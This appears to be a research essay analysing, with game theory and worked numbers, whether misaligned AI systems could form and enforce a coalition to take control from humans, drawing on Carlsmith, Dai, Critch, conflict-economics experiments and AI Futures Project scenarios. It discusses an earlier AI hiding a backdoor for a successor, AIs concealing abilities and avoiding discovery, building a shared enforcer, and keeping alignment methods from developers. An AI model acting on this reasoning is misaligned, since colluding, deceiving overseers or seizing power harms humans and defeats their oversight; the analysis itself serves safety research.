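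Polborn and Polborn find that three-way power-sharing is unstable for most values of α, and that the stable cases involve a narrow range of unequal powers. Their main model assumes that fighting destroys nothing. If it does cause destruction, the last two survivors are more likely to keep the peace, but this can leave a third member worse off. For example, with powers of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 and an α of 2.2, the three-way arrangement is stable if fighting destroys nothing. But if evenly matched fights destroy a lot and lopsided ones destroy little, the strongest member attacks the weakest. The middle member stays out because it knows that the two survivors won't want to fight each other.

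Polborn and Polborn use the Second Triumvirate in Rome as an example. Octavian and Mark Antony were strong, Lepidus was weak, and the three shared power peacefully for several years. In 36 BC, Octavian moved against Lepidus, and Antony did not intervene. Octavian then defeated Antony and ruled alone. The First Triumvirate became a pair when Crassus died in battle in 53 BC, and Caesar and Pompey were at war within five years. Both outcomes fit the prediction that pairs are unstable, although there were many other reasons for civil war in Rome.

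Germany and the Soviet Union, a pair from the start, secretly agreed in August 1939 to divide Poland and invaded it from both sides the following month. Their hostility did not stop them from agreeing on the division or carrying it out, and by the time Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, it was too late to help Poland. The case is a poor test of any particular theory, because Hitler wanted territory further east, which the division of Poland did not give him.

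A coalition against humans could therefore form even if the winners would later break their bargain. In the example from the first section, A and B stayed apart because they expected a fight that would destroy half the prize. If the fight destroyed only a tenth, joining would be worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27 to each, more than the fallback of 0.2. Two equally strong systems might then join without agreeing on shares, provided that preparing for the later fight did not weaken their joint effort too much.

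### Deals between earlier and later systems

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers a deal between AI systems of different generations. An earlier system has no hope of escaping human control, so it hides a backdoor in code for a later system to use. It hopes the later system will take over and give some of its power to the earlier system's goals. By the time the later system can repay the earlier one, it already has the help it needed, and the earlier system may no longer be running.

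The two systems may never be able to talk, so they can't negotiate a share either. The earlier system has to predict both whether the later one will share the prize and how much it will think it owes. Suppose the risk that humans discover the help is an expected loss of 0.05 to the earlier system, on a scale where the whole prize is worth 1, and that the takeover has a 0.6 chance of success with the help. If the earlier system expects a tenth of the prize in return, helping is worthwhile only if it thinks the later system is at least 83 per cent likely to hand over that share. If it expects a third, 25 per cent is enough. But the larger the share owed, the more the later system can gain by keeping the whole prize.

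Carlsmith compares the deal to Parfit's Hitchhiker, a problem in decision theory. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will give them a lift only if they will pay on reaching town. The traveller would promise to pay, but once in town no longer needs the driver. If the driver can accurately predict whether the traveller will pay, only travellers who would pay get a lift. Yudkowsky thinks advanced AI systems could cooperate in this way. The earlier system would help only if it predicted that the later one would keep the bargain, and the later one would keep it because it understood that the help had depended on that prediction.

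A deal between an earlier AI system and a later one requires the earlier system to predict how a more capable system that doesn't exist yet will behave. A vague expectation of gratitude wouldn't be enough, because the later system would have no reason to think that its own choice had affected whether it received help. Carlsmith doubts that such deals would be easy for AI systems only somewhat more capable than humans, and thinks Yudkowsky assumes too quickly that they would be feasible. Even when two systems can interact directly, a commitment written into one of them is useful only if that system can modify itself in the right way and the other can verify the change. Both would probably also have to hide the extent of these abilities from humans.

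The deal would matter less if the later system had similar goals, since the earlier one could then help it without expecting anything in return. Carlsmith expects similarly trained AI systems to have values closer to each other's than to a given human's, but notes that different training could still make their values diverge widely. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects many misaligned systems to be unsure what they would value on reflection, and therefore less sure that other systems would share their goals. One reader objected that being unsure of your own values is no reason to be less sure that others share them.

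A similar deal could be made within a single training run. If training keeps changing a system's goals, its successive versions might agree to share any future power among all the goals they have had. But only the last version would be able to take power, and Carlsmith notes that the earlier versions might have less bargaining power if training always ends with the same kind of goal. The last version could then be confident of being last without conceding anything to the others.

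## How an expected fight over the spoils weakens the alliance beforehand

So far A and B have had a fixed 0.6 chance of taking control, whatever they expected to happen afterwards. In practice the chance would depend on how hard each tried, and a system that expects its partner to turn on it has less reason to try hard. Economists who study conflict call a version of this the alliance formation puzzle. In the standard models, two players who ally against a third do worse than if all three had fought separately, yet countries, companies and politicians often form alliances.

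Konishi and Pan (2021), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, trace the puzzle to two disadvantages of alliances. Winning is worth less to allies because they will waste part of the prize fighting over it. Each ally would also like the other to do the work, since both benefit from victory regardless of who does it. They have this incentive to free-ride even if they are sure to split the prize peacefully.

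### Two fights, one after the other

The model behind the puzzle comes from Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*. Three players want a prize worth 1 to whoever gets it. Each chooses an effort r, which costs r²/2 whether or not the player wins. If all three fight at once, player 1 wins with probability

n₁r₁ / (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + n₃r₃),

where n₁, n₂ and n₃ measure the players' power. Players 2 and 3 can instead postpone their quarrel. They first fight player 1 together and then, if they win, fight each other for the whole prize. They choose their efforts separately, and they can't make binding promises about effort or about the prize.

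Suppose the three are equally powerful. In the second fight, each ally has an even chance of winning and spends an effort of 1/2, which reduces its payoff by 1/8, so reaching that fight is worth 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8. In the first fight, player 1 competes for a prize worth 1, while each ally competes for a prize worth 3/8 and hopes that its partner will make most of the effort. Each ally spends an effort of 0.22, less than half the 0.47 it would spend in a three-way fight. Player 1's effort rises slightly, to 0.50.

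The table compares this outcome with a three-way fight. It also shows results from the same equations for allies who split the prize evenly, and for allies who jointly choose their efforts in the first fight to maximise their combined payoff.

| Arrangement | Chance that one of the two allies gets the prize | Value to each ally | Value to player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way fight, no alliance | 67% | 0.222 | 0.222 |
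| Alliance, then a fight | 46% | 0.151 | 0.412 |
| Alliance, then a fight, with joint efforts | 55% | 0.160 | 0.326 |
| Alliance with an even split | 50% | 0.219 | 0.375 |
| Alliance with an even split and joint efforts | 59% | 0.232 | 0.293 |

Most of the allies' losses come from the expected fight over the spoils. If the two agree on an even split, they do nearly as well as they would have without an alliance. Coordinating their efforts without agreeing on a split helps much less. The alliance leaves them better off only if they do both.

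Esteban and Sákovics then varied the players' power and compared the payoffs numerically. They found some distributions of power where one of the two allies would gain from the alliance, but none where both would. The allies' combined payoff was always lower than in a three-way fight, and the third player always gained. Similar goals don't make the alliance worthwhile either. If each ally values the other's victory half as much as its own, the alliance is worth 0.33 to each of them, but a three-way fight is worth 0.39. The difference disappears only when their goals are identical.

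These results assume that effort is costly and that players choose how much to exert. Esteban and Sákovics point out that in earlier models with fixed efforts, two of three players always ally if joining forces makes them stronger than the sum of their parts. The results also assume that the allies' efforts add up, so neither needs the other's particular skills, and that the allies have to fight each other for the prize and cannot divide it.

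The model also assumes that each player has a decent chance of winning alone, so the alternative to an alliance is a three-way fight worth 0.22. This assumption fits A and B badly, because neither could beat humans alone and their alternative is to stay within human-run arrangements. The finding that allies would do better to fight separately therefore doesn't carry over to them, but the loss of effort might.

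### Experiments with a prize to share

Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, tested what people do when they can choose whether to fight their ally. They recruited 282 students at the University of Munich, who played 24 rounds for a prize of 450 tokens, worth 10 euros. Each round had up to three stages:

1. Two allies and a lone opponent each chose how many tokens to spend, and nobody got these back. Each side's chance of winning equalled its share of the total spending.
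2. If the allies won, each voted to split the prize or to fight for it. If they disagreed, they fought nine times out of ten.
3. If they fought, each again chose how much to spend, and the winner took all 450 tokens.

Two players who care only about money would each spend 112.5 tokens on a fight in the last stage. The fight would be worth 225 − 112.5 = 112.5 to each on average, half of the 225 each would get from an even split, so they should never fight. Because each ally then expects 225 from victory, the two should together spend 50 in the first stage against the opponent's 100, and win a third of the time.

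The experiment had four versions. In the basic one, a peaceful split was even. In the second, one ally would get 70 per cent and the other 30 per cent, assigned at random after they had won. Even the smaller share was 135 tokens, more than the expected value of a fight. In the other two versions the split was even, but before the first stage the allies had to declare whether they intended to split or fight. The declarations were secret in one version and visible to all three players in the other, and they were not binding in either.

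| Version | Allies who voted to fight | Victorious alliances that fought |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| Unequal split | 32.6% | 54.5% |
| Even split, secret declarations | 16.8% | 27.5% |
| Even split, public declarations | 14.4% | 25.4% |

The unequal split more than doubled the rate of fighting, mostly because of the allies who stood to get 30 per cent. On average, those who fought spent 165 tokens and were left with 60, less than half the smaller share they had turned down.

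The allies seem to have anticipated this. Ke and colleagues estimate that in the later rounds, allies with an even split spent about 54 tokens each against the common opponent, and those with an unequal split spent about 17 fewer. If we combine the rates of fighting with the average result of a fight, victory was worth about 185 tokens to an ally with an even split and 135 to one with an unequal split, so a large drop in effort makes sense. Both groups still spent more than the theory predicts, as people usually do in such contests.

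Promises of peace made no significant difference. Of the allies who had to declare their intentions publicly, 89 per cent said they would split, but they fought about as often as allies who had declared nothing. Announcing a fight, however, led the partner to spend about 31 fewer tokens against the opponent, presumably because people believed the announcement.

An ally who had spent more than its partner in the first stage was more likely to vote for a fight, and the larger the gap in spending, the more both spent on fighting each other. Ke and colleagues suggest that these players may have felt entitled to the prize, wanted to recover what they had spent, or wanted to punish a partner who had done too little.

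In a related experiment, reported in *Brothers in arms*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) gave victorious allies no choice about how to divide the 450 tokens. Some always split them evenly, and others always had to fight for them. The prospect of a fight halves the value of victory to each ally, from 225 tokens to 112.5. In theory, this reduces the allies' combined spending from 50 tokens to 18 and their chance of winning from a third to a fifth.

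In an early version of the paper, based on sessions run in 2010, allies who would have to fight each other spent about as much against the opponent as those who would split the spoils, although more of them admitted afterwards to having tried to free-ride (48 per cent, compared with about 32 per cent). Ke and colleagues suggested that some players enjoyed the contest itself, or spent heavily in the first fight to intimidate their partner before the second. In the published results, however, allies who expected a fight did contribute less, and they later fought each other harder than strangers did, according to the Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012). I trust the direction of the effect, since the experiment with unequal splits found the same one, but not its size.

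In both experiments, the researchers assigned players to alliances. When Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) let players choose, weakly motivated players wanted to join an alliance and rely on their partner, while strongly motivated ones preferred to stand alone. But players seemed to try harder in alliances they had chosen.

### Ways out of the puzzle

Allies can avoid this problem most directly by sharing the prize without a fight. Esteban and Sákovics found in earlier work that alliances may form if the allies can divide the prize in proportion to what each would have won by fighting, at least when their opponent is much weaker than the two combined. This exception is worrying for humans, who might be in the opponent's position.

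Konrad and Kovenock (2009) show in *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints* that limited budgets can also help alliances form, when the limits are of intermediate size. In a simplified example, the highest spender wins a prize of 100 and everyone pays what they spent. A rich player can spend 40, and two poorer ones can each spend 25 in each fight. Alone, neither poorer player can expect to gain anything, because the rich player can always outspend them. Together, they can spend 50. If they win and then fight each other over the prize, each spends its full 25 for an even chance of 100, so victory is worth 50 − 25 = 25 to each. They can therefore beat the rich player by spending just over 20 each and still come out ahead.

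With a limit of 15, the two could spend only 30 together, and the rich player could still outspend them. With a limit of 35, they would have more than enough to win, but they would then waste so much fighting each other that victory would be worth only 15 to each. They would therefore be unwilling to spend more than 30 in total, and the rich player would win again. The limit has to be high enough for them to beat the rich player together, but low enough to restrain their spending against each other afterwards.

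Konishi and Pan consider allies whose efforts complement each other. In one case of their formula, two allies who each contribute an effort of 1 have a combined effort of 4. They find that when efforts are moderately complementary, competing alliances can form and leave everyone better off than a general fight would. If efforts are too easy to substitute, members leave, and if efforts are too complementary, everyone wants to join the same alliance, so the general fight happens inside it.

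Boudreau and Sanders, in *Tullock contest alliances with proportional prize-sharing agreements*, add a rule that divides the prize according to what each ally contributed. Suppose the allies contribute a and b and their opponent contributes c. The alliance wins with probability (a + b) / (a + b + c), and the first ally then gets a / (a + b) of the prize. Its expected share is therefore a / (a + b + c), the same as if all three had fought separately. The rule removes the reason to free-ride, but the allies still need another reason to join forces. In this model, they do so because they lower each other's costs. They also need a way to measure contributions and enforce the rule.

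Some models find that rivalry between the allies is less harmful, or even useful. Garfinkel (2002) shows that stable alliances can form even though the winners will fight over what they produce together, because free-riding makes the main conflict less intense and so less wasteful. According to Esteban and Sákovics, this happens only when there are many contestants. Contrary to the Munich experiments, Niou and Zeigler's model in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* finds that rivalry makes allies commit more resources and free-ride less, which raises their chance of victory. This could happen in practice if, for example, whatever an ally builds for the first fight is still available for the second.

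### What changes for AI systems

Some of the fighting in Munich seems to come from human psychology. The students with the smaller share gave up money to avoid being worse off than their partner, and Ke and colleagues connect this with theories in which evolution favours those who do better than their rivals. AI systems might not share this motive unless they picked up human attitudes in training. The loss of effort doesn't depend on this motive, though, because anyone who expects to gain less from winning has less reason to work for it.

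How much the loss of effort matters depends on how much effort a takeover would need. Suppose A and B each have one unit of computing power, and their chance of success is x / (x + 4/3), where x is the total they commit to the takeover. If they commit everything, the chance is 0.6, as before. They expect an even fight afterwards that will destroy a tenth of the prize, so a successful takeover is worth 0.45 of the prize to each. Each may hold back some computing power to prepare for that fight.

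| Fraction that each holds back | Chance of success | Value of joining to each | Value of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The coalition can survive a good deal of mutual suspicion here, but it fails if each system holds back about half of its computing power. If the systems could get the same 0.6 chance of success with a twentieth of their computing power, each could keep the rest in reserve without harming the attempt. They would also have little reason to hold back if the takeover didn't use up their computing power, since they could use the same machines for the takeover and the later fight over the spoils.

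In Yudkowsky's example of the designer and the checker, the checker contributes only its approval of a design. Approval takes almost no effort, but the plan fails without it, so the checker can't leave the work to its partner. Free-riding seems more likely among systems only somewhat more capable than humans, which might need months of hidden preparation. Their main burden might be the risk of exposure, and each would prefer its partner to take the incriminating steps. But leaving those steps to its partner would protect a system only if humans who caught the partner didn't also find evidence against the system.

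Even if neither system holds anything back, the coalition can fail if striking first gives a large enough advantage in the later fight. Suppose whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.9 and the fight destroys 40 per cent of the prize. Attacking first is then worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 of the prize, more than an even split, so each system has a reason to attack before the other does. If each is equally likely to strike first, victory over humans is worth an average of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the prize to each. With a 0.6 chance of that victory, joining the coalition is worth 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and both would rather stay out.

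## Enforcement by a jointly built successor or by mutual dependence

AI systems that expect to fight over the gains of collusion could instead build a new AI system together, design it to carry out their agreed division, and give it control of everything they have, including the means of fighting. Dai suggested this in 2008, and it is now a common answer to how AI systems with different goals could trust each other.

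In Dai's version, the successor tries to maximise a weighted average of the two original systems' utility functions, the scores each system gives to possible outcomes. The two systems would only have to check their successor once, while building it, whereas the owners of merged companies have to keep watching managers who pursue their own interests. Dai thought this check would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. On this reasoning, a whole society of AI systems might merge voluntarily into one. Systems that could not merge might instead rewrite their own goals to match, with a trusted third party confirming that everyone had done so, though the last two groups to merge would have no third party left.

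A successor could solve some of the commitment problems that arise after a takeover. In the earlier case, for example, A attacks B, its equal for now, because B will soon be stronger. If both hand their resources to a successor, B's future strength no longer matters. Each could expect 45 per cent of the prize by fighting today, so both would gain from a merger that gave A between 45 and 55 per cent.

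### Why a weighted sum may not split anything

Suppose the successor gives A's goal a weight of w and B's goal a weight of 1 − w. If A's share of the prize is s and both goals are linear, the successor maximises

w × s + (1 − w) × (1 − s) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1) × s.

The successor gives A everything when w is above 1/2, because every increase in A's share raises the total, and gives B everything when w is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, all divisions have the same total, so the successor has no reason to prefer one. The result is different if each system values its share at the square root of its size.

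| Weight on A's goal | A's share if both goals are linear | A's share if both have square-root goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 31% |
| 0.49 | 0% | 48% |
| 0.50 | Any | 50% |
| 0.51 | 100% | 52% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 69% |

A weighted sum also works for linear systems that want different things. In the earlier example of planets and stars, any weight between 0.1 and 0.9 gives the planets to the paperclip maximiser and the stars to its rival, so they would have little reason to argue about the exact weight. The method fails when two linear systems want the same resources, which is also when their interests conflict most.

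Two months after proposing mergers, Dai (2008) described a related problem in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. One AI succeeds if it turns at least 60 per cent of the universe into paperclips, and another if it turns at least 60 per cent into staples. A successor that added up their scores would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed and ignore the other. The AI with the less likely goal would foresee this and refuse to merge. Both might accept an even chance of either outcome, but standard decision theory does not allow a successor to prefer a gamble to both of its possible outcomes.

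A and B could solve this by holding a lottery before they fix the successor's goal. They would agree on the odds, hand over their resources, and then draw to decide whose goal the successor adopts. Linear systems would accept the lottery as readily as a guaranteed split. This order also keeps the loser from fighting the result, because it would have given up its resources before the draw.

The successor could instead guard a border between two territories and let each system do as it liked on its own side. A third option is to give the successor a goal that rewards balance. If x is the amount of the prize that goes to A and y the amount that goes to B, a successor that maximises

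xᵃ × y¹⁻ᵃ

gives A a fraction a of the total. With a at 1/2, this leads to the same even split as the Nash product, x × y. But the plain product would make the successor reckless. Doubling both amounts quadruples x × y, so the successor would accept a 30 per cent chance of doubling everything and a 70 per cent chance of losing it all. That gamble would cut what A and B each expect by 40 per cent. The formula with exponents that add up to 1 avoids this.

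All of these methods require A and B to choose a number: the odds of the lottery, the position of the border, or the value of a. In the original example, any number from 1/3 to 2/3 would leave both at least as well off as their fallbacks, so A and B would still have to choose which division the successor could enforce. Equal weights are not a neutral choice, because their effect depends on the scale used for each system's values.

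Supporters of mergers tend to expect that each system's weight in the successor's goals would reflect how a war between the systems would have gone. A system that could destroy half of what its partner valued would get a larger weight. Critics object that this rewards systems for building weapons before they merge. Supporters reply that both sides could predict how the arms race would end, write the result into the successor and skip the race, though this works only if their predictions match.

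### When the members disagree about the facts

A successor also needs beliefs to act on, and averaging the members' beliefs can make both worse off. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 units. Trying a combination costs $1, which each AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2 units to it. Each is 90 per cent sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. If they stayed separate, each would try its own combination and expect 2.7 units. A successor with averaged beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance, expect only 1.35 units from trying it, and leave the safe shut, so both AIs would rather not merge.

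Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out what a jointly owned machine should do when its owners disagree about the facts. The paper is about countries, companies or couples who share an AI system, but the mathematics applies to any two parties. Critch looks for Pareto optimal policies, which are those that cannot be changed to benefit one party without harming the other, as each party judges by its own beliefs. Such a policy must evaluate each party's goal using that party's beliefs, and must multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party assigned to what the machine has since observed. The party that predicts better therefore gains influence over what the machine tries to achieve.

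In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. If the robot instead gave their utilities equal fixed weights, it would always cut the cake in half, and each would get 20. Critch proves that every policy based on fixed weights is worse than this colour-based policy for at least one of them.

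The shift can be fast. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and each month A gives a probability of 60 per cent to what then happens while B gives it 50 per cent. After 20 months, A's weight is 38 times B's, or about 97 per cent of the total. If both goals are linear and the weights start equal, a single observation that A predicted slightly better would be enough for the successor to favour A completely, at least until B's predictions caught up.

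Each party may still agree, because each expects to win the bet. If A and B were each 90 per cent sure that the decisive observation would favour them, each would value joining the coalition at 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, compared with 0.30 for an even split. At least one of them must be badly wrong. Overconfidence about something the successor can observe gives the parties an extra reason to agree, unlike overconfidence about a war, which can leave them with no deal that both would accept.

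Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already decided not to change their own in response. Real negotiators would wonder why the other side was so keen to bet. They might also misreport their beliefs, or exaggerate their fallbacks to get a higher starting weight. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, and a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal. As Critch notes, the weights may not even identify a single division, and they don't for two linear systems with equal weights. The suggested remedy is to alter the parties' goals very slightly so that one division is best.

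### Merging before or after the takeover

Some writers expect AI systems to build the successor only after humans have lost, because humans would notice if the systems built it earlier. By then, a strong member may no longer want one. In the earlier case, A could expect 81 per cent of the prize by fighting B. Before the takeover, A's alternative to the coalition is its fallback of 0.2, so it would accept an even split and a successor to enforce it. Afterwards, A won't merge for less than 81 per cent, so B won't join the coalition in the first place. Equally strong systems can wait until after the takeover to build the successor if striking first gives little advantage, because each could expect only 45 per cent from a fight.

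With three members, the ability to merge can make it harder to agree on shares. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, systems with powers of 3, 4 and 5 stay together because if any two eliminated the third, the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker. Merging into a single successor removes that risk, so systems 3 and 4 could merge, defeat 5 and divide the whole prize. System 5 could try to prevent this by offering one of them a better deal.

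No division among the three is safe from such offers. The two systems with the smallest shares together get at most two thirds of the prize, and they could take all of it by merging against the third. In game theory, this is called an empty core, meaning that under any division, some subgroup could make all its members better off by leaving. The bidding would end once either two of the systems or all three had merged, but the theory doesn't predict which.

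### Needing each other

Members could also keep to a bargain because each needs what the other provides. Before a takeover, this dependence may arise without any planning. If neither A nor B can defeat humans alone, whichever betrays the other loses its own chance of winning.

After the takeover, the AI systems would have to create mutual dependence deliberately. For example, system A could run all the chip factories and system B all the power stations, so that a fight would ruin both. A system with a 90 per cent chance of winning will keep to an even split only if fighting would destroy at least 44 per cent of the prize.

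This dependence probably wouldn't last, because A could learn to run power stations. Suppose A would need five years to replace everything B did, and would produce nothing in the meantime. The delay would reduce the prize's present value to A by about 38 per cent if A discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, but by only about 5 per cent if it discounts the future by 1 per cent a year. Mutual dependence therefore restrains impatient systems much better than patient ones, which would care most about a very long future.

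### Three fictional treaties

Both kinds of enforcement appear in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Two misaligned AI systems, the American Agent-4 and the Chinese Deep-1, agree to attempt a takeover and share the gains, because each would probably end up powerless if it faced the United States alone. Neither trusts the other, and each would do best to cooperate for now and defect once it could seize power by itself. They therefore combine hundreds of thousands of their copies into a single organisation that runs throughout the Chinese company. The scenario compares this to a corporate merger.

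Agent-4's main contribution is its knowledge of algorithms, which soon makes Deep-1 nearly as capable as Agent-4. The Chinese company renames the improved system Deep-2 and stops running Agent-4, which by then has copies elsewhere. Deep-2 now needs Agent-4 much less, but the alliance holds because both still face Elara-3, an American system that serves humans and has far more computing power.

By December 2027, Deep-2 and Agent-4 put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 per cent and expect it to fall. They offer Elara-3 a settlement that lets it do as it likes with Earth and divides the rest of the universe among the three systems. Deep-2 gets 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 per cent, and Elara-3 gets 25 per cent on behalf of the United States and its allies.

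The AI Futures Project attributes the 2:1 split between Deep-2 and Agent-4 to their relative power. Deep-2 has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much stronger than any country that hosts Agent-4. The scenario does not describe any bargaining over the ratio.

The split with Elara-3 is decided differently. The two misaligned systems would probably lose a war, but they can demand three quarters of space because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and would rather have a small share than risk losing everything. This deal is far better for them than attempting a takeover. If they had a 10 per cent chance of winning and then split the prize 2:1, the attempt would be worth about 7 per cent of the prize to Deep-2 and 3 per cent to Agent-4.

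Elara-3's reason for accepting is harder to see. Suppose it values a share of space at the square root of that share and would win a war with probability 0.9. A quarter of space is then worth 0.5 to it, while a war that destroys nothing is worth 0.9. The war would have to destroy about 44 per cent of the value of winning for Elara-3 to prefer the deal. A war with biological weapons might be that destructive, but then Elara-3 would be giving up space mainly to stop the other two from carrying out a threat.

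The three AI systems design a new one, Consensus-1, to enforce the settlement. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and manufacturing enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. Until those chips are ready, the governments that signed the public part of the treaty shut down about 90 per cent of the computing power used for AI and rely on inspections. Agent-4 and Deep-2 stay ready to return to their takeover plan.

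The scenario's lead author considers it plausible that the deal would succeed and plausible that it would fail, and chose success largely because it was easier to write about. Even at the end, the three AIs are "not entirely confident" that Consensus-1 has the goals they tried to give it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped choose the events, finds the path to the treaty a little too fast and too optimistic. He suggests that the United States might have kept racing and won, or that a world war might have followed.

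The idea of Consensus-1 comes from AI 2027, an earlier scenario by the same group. Both of its alternative endings include a treaty between an American and a Chinese AI.

| Scenario | Parties to the secret deal | Division | Role of the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | Two misaligned systems | Not stated | Pursues a compromise between their goals |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | One misaligned system and one that serves its American developers | Most of space to the stronger, American side | Enforces the treaty |
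| 2026 scenario | Two misaligned systems and one that serves humans | 50%, 25% and 25% of space | Enforces the treaty |

In the race ending of AI 2027, the new system is a merger of the kind that Dai proposed. Its official goal is for both America and China to flourish, but it actually inherits the goals of the two misaligned systems that built it, which preferred a compromise to a fight. AI 2027 doesn't specify the share or weight that each system's goals receive. According to a note, the Chinese system may have somewhat different goals, but the details did not seem important. The ending therefore assumes that the two systems could agree on a division.

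The slowdown ending describes the terms in more detail. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, is misaligned and cares little about Earth. The American system, Safer-4, is stronger and gets most of space, through a process closer to calculation than negotiation. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for an extra few per cent of the resources. The two systems want different things, and this trade benefits both at China's expense.

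The two sides in the slowdown ending replace their old chips gradually and at the same pace, so that neither can gain by backing out halfway. Suppose A and B each have 100 units of computing power and transfer 10 at a time to a successor, with A going first. If B refuses to follow after A's first transfer, it has 100 units against A's 90. If each side's chance of winning a fight is proportional to its computing power, B would win 53 per cent of the time. But if the fight destroyed a tenth of the prize, B could expect only 47 per cent of the original prize, less than the half it would get from an even split.

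Backing out soon becomes even less attractive, because the successor would side with A. After A's fifth transfer, B would have 60 units against a combined 140, and its chance of winning would fall to 30 per cent. If A had instead transferred everything at once to a successor that was not yet working, B would have faced no opposition. AI 2027 adds that the sides need not find every chip, because once most chips run the new system, an attacker would first have to win a civil war.

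These scenarios show how a treaty might work, but they are weak evidence that AI systems would agree to one. The same group wrote all three, and the later scenario borrowed its enforcer from the earlier one. The later scenario's lead author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, and then one in which Consensus-1 upheld the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. The author does not know whether these problems reflect a real feature of the world or a lack of imagination.

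### What the plan assumes

To build a successor, A and B would have to work out how to give an AI system the goals its makers want, which their own developers failed to do. In the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-4 faces this problem even though it is building a successor for itself alone. It starts with little more understanding of AI goals than humans have, and its own goals are a mix of conflicting drives. Even with 300,000 copies working on the problem, each thinking 60 times as fast as a human, it puts off most of the hard questions. It gives its successor the simpler goal of keeping the world safe for Agent-4.

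Two systems with tangled goals could not write down a weighted sum of those goals. They might find the parts of their networks that represent what they value and train a successor on the average of those parts' outputs, but nobody knows whether the parts would be separate enough from the rest of each network. A successor that only guards a border between the two systems has an easier task, since it doesn't have to understand what either one wants.

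A and B could accept some risk that the successor would be unfaithful, even if that would leave both with nothing. If they have a 0.6 chance of taking control and would split the prize evenly, joining is worth 0.30 to each when the successor is certain to be faithful. If the successor is only two thirds likely to be faithful, joining is worth 0.2, the same as their fallback. But if A and B are equally strong and a fight after the takeover would destroy only a tenth of the prize, they would rather fight than trust a successor that was less than 90 per cent likely to be faithful.

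Each member must also be able to check the design. Dai may be right that a new system is easier to check than an old one, but the check has to catch a flaw that a clever partner has hidden on purpose. In the 2026 scenario, many governments accept Consensus-1 because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is and understand far less than the AIs that designed it. Consensus-1 eventually helps bring down some of those governments. A coalition member much less capable than its partners would be in the same position.

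The members would also have to avoid discovery while they built the successor. If discovery led humans to shut both systems down, a one in three chance of it would cancel the gain from an even split, reducing 0.30 to 0.20. If the successor were also only 90 per cent likely to be faithful, a 26 per cent chance of discovery would cancel the gain. The fictional AIs avoid this risk by persuading governments to build the enforcer openly as part of a peace treaty. Without such a pretext, A and B would have to work in secret or wait until after the takeover, when the stronger one might no longer agree.

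Some AI safety researchers suspect that the tools this plan requires would help developers as well as misaligned systems. If A had a reliable way to check a new system's goals, developers could use it on A. Supporters of the plan can reply that A would keep the method to itself, as Agent-4 tries to do in AI 2027. In the slowdown ending, however, its developers catch it hiding what it has learned about the inner workings of AI systems and shut it down before it can build a successor.

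## Humans as a rival bidder for a coalition member

A member of a coalition against humans could also make a deal with humans. If AI system A tells them what system B is planning, they may reward A and shut B down. Competition authorities already use this method against cartels by offering amnesty to a member that reports the others.

In the original example, A values staying within human-run arrangements at 0.20 and joining B for an even split at 0.30. Humans could keep A loyal by promising it slightly more than another tenth of the prize. B could then offer A up to two thirds of the prize, which would be worth 0.40 to A and leave B with no gain. To match that, humans would need to promise A a little over a fifth of the prize on top of what it already has. That is a large share, but giving it up is better for humans than a 0.6 chance of losing everything. Humans can therefore outbid B if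 A believes their promise.

A smaller reward could also work by making the two systems suspicious of each other. A one in three chance of discovery would cancel A's gain from an even split, so A would refuse to collude if it thought B was more likely than that to inform on it.

### Three players and no safe division

To see how far this rivalry could go, suppose that any two of the three players (A, B and humans) can take control of everything and divide it between them. Let a, b and h be their shares, which add up to 1. For a division to be in the core, no pair can be able to gain by leaving, which requires

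a + b ≥ 1, a + h ≥ 1 and b + h ≥ 1.

Adding the three conditions gives 2 × (a + b + h) ≥ 3. But the shares add up to 1, so the left side is 2. No division meets all three conditions, so the core is empty, as it is for three AI systems that can merge. For example, if A and B agree on half each, humans can offer A 0.6 and keep 0.4. B can win A back by offering it 0.7 and keeping 0.3. Humans can then offer B 0.4.

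Now suppose that humans are a weaker ally. A and B can still take everything together, but a pair that includes humans can secure only w. The conditions become

a + b ≥ 1, a + h ≥ w and b + h ≥ w.

The first condition leaves nothing for humans, so h = 0. The other two then require both a and b to be at least w. Since a and b add up to 1, this is possible only if w is at most 1/2. In that case, any division that gives A between w and 1 − w, and B the rest, is stable.

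| Value of w | Stable shares for A | What humans keep if they hire one system for half the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | They can't afford it |
| 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | They can't afford it |
| 0.5 | Exactly 0.5 | Nothing |
| 0.6 | None | 0.1 |
| 1 | None | 0.5 |

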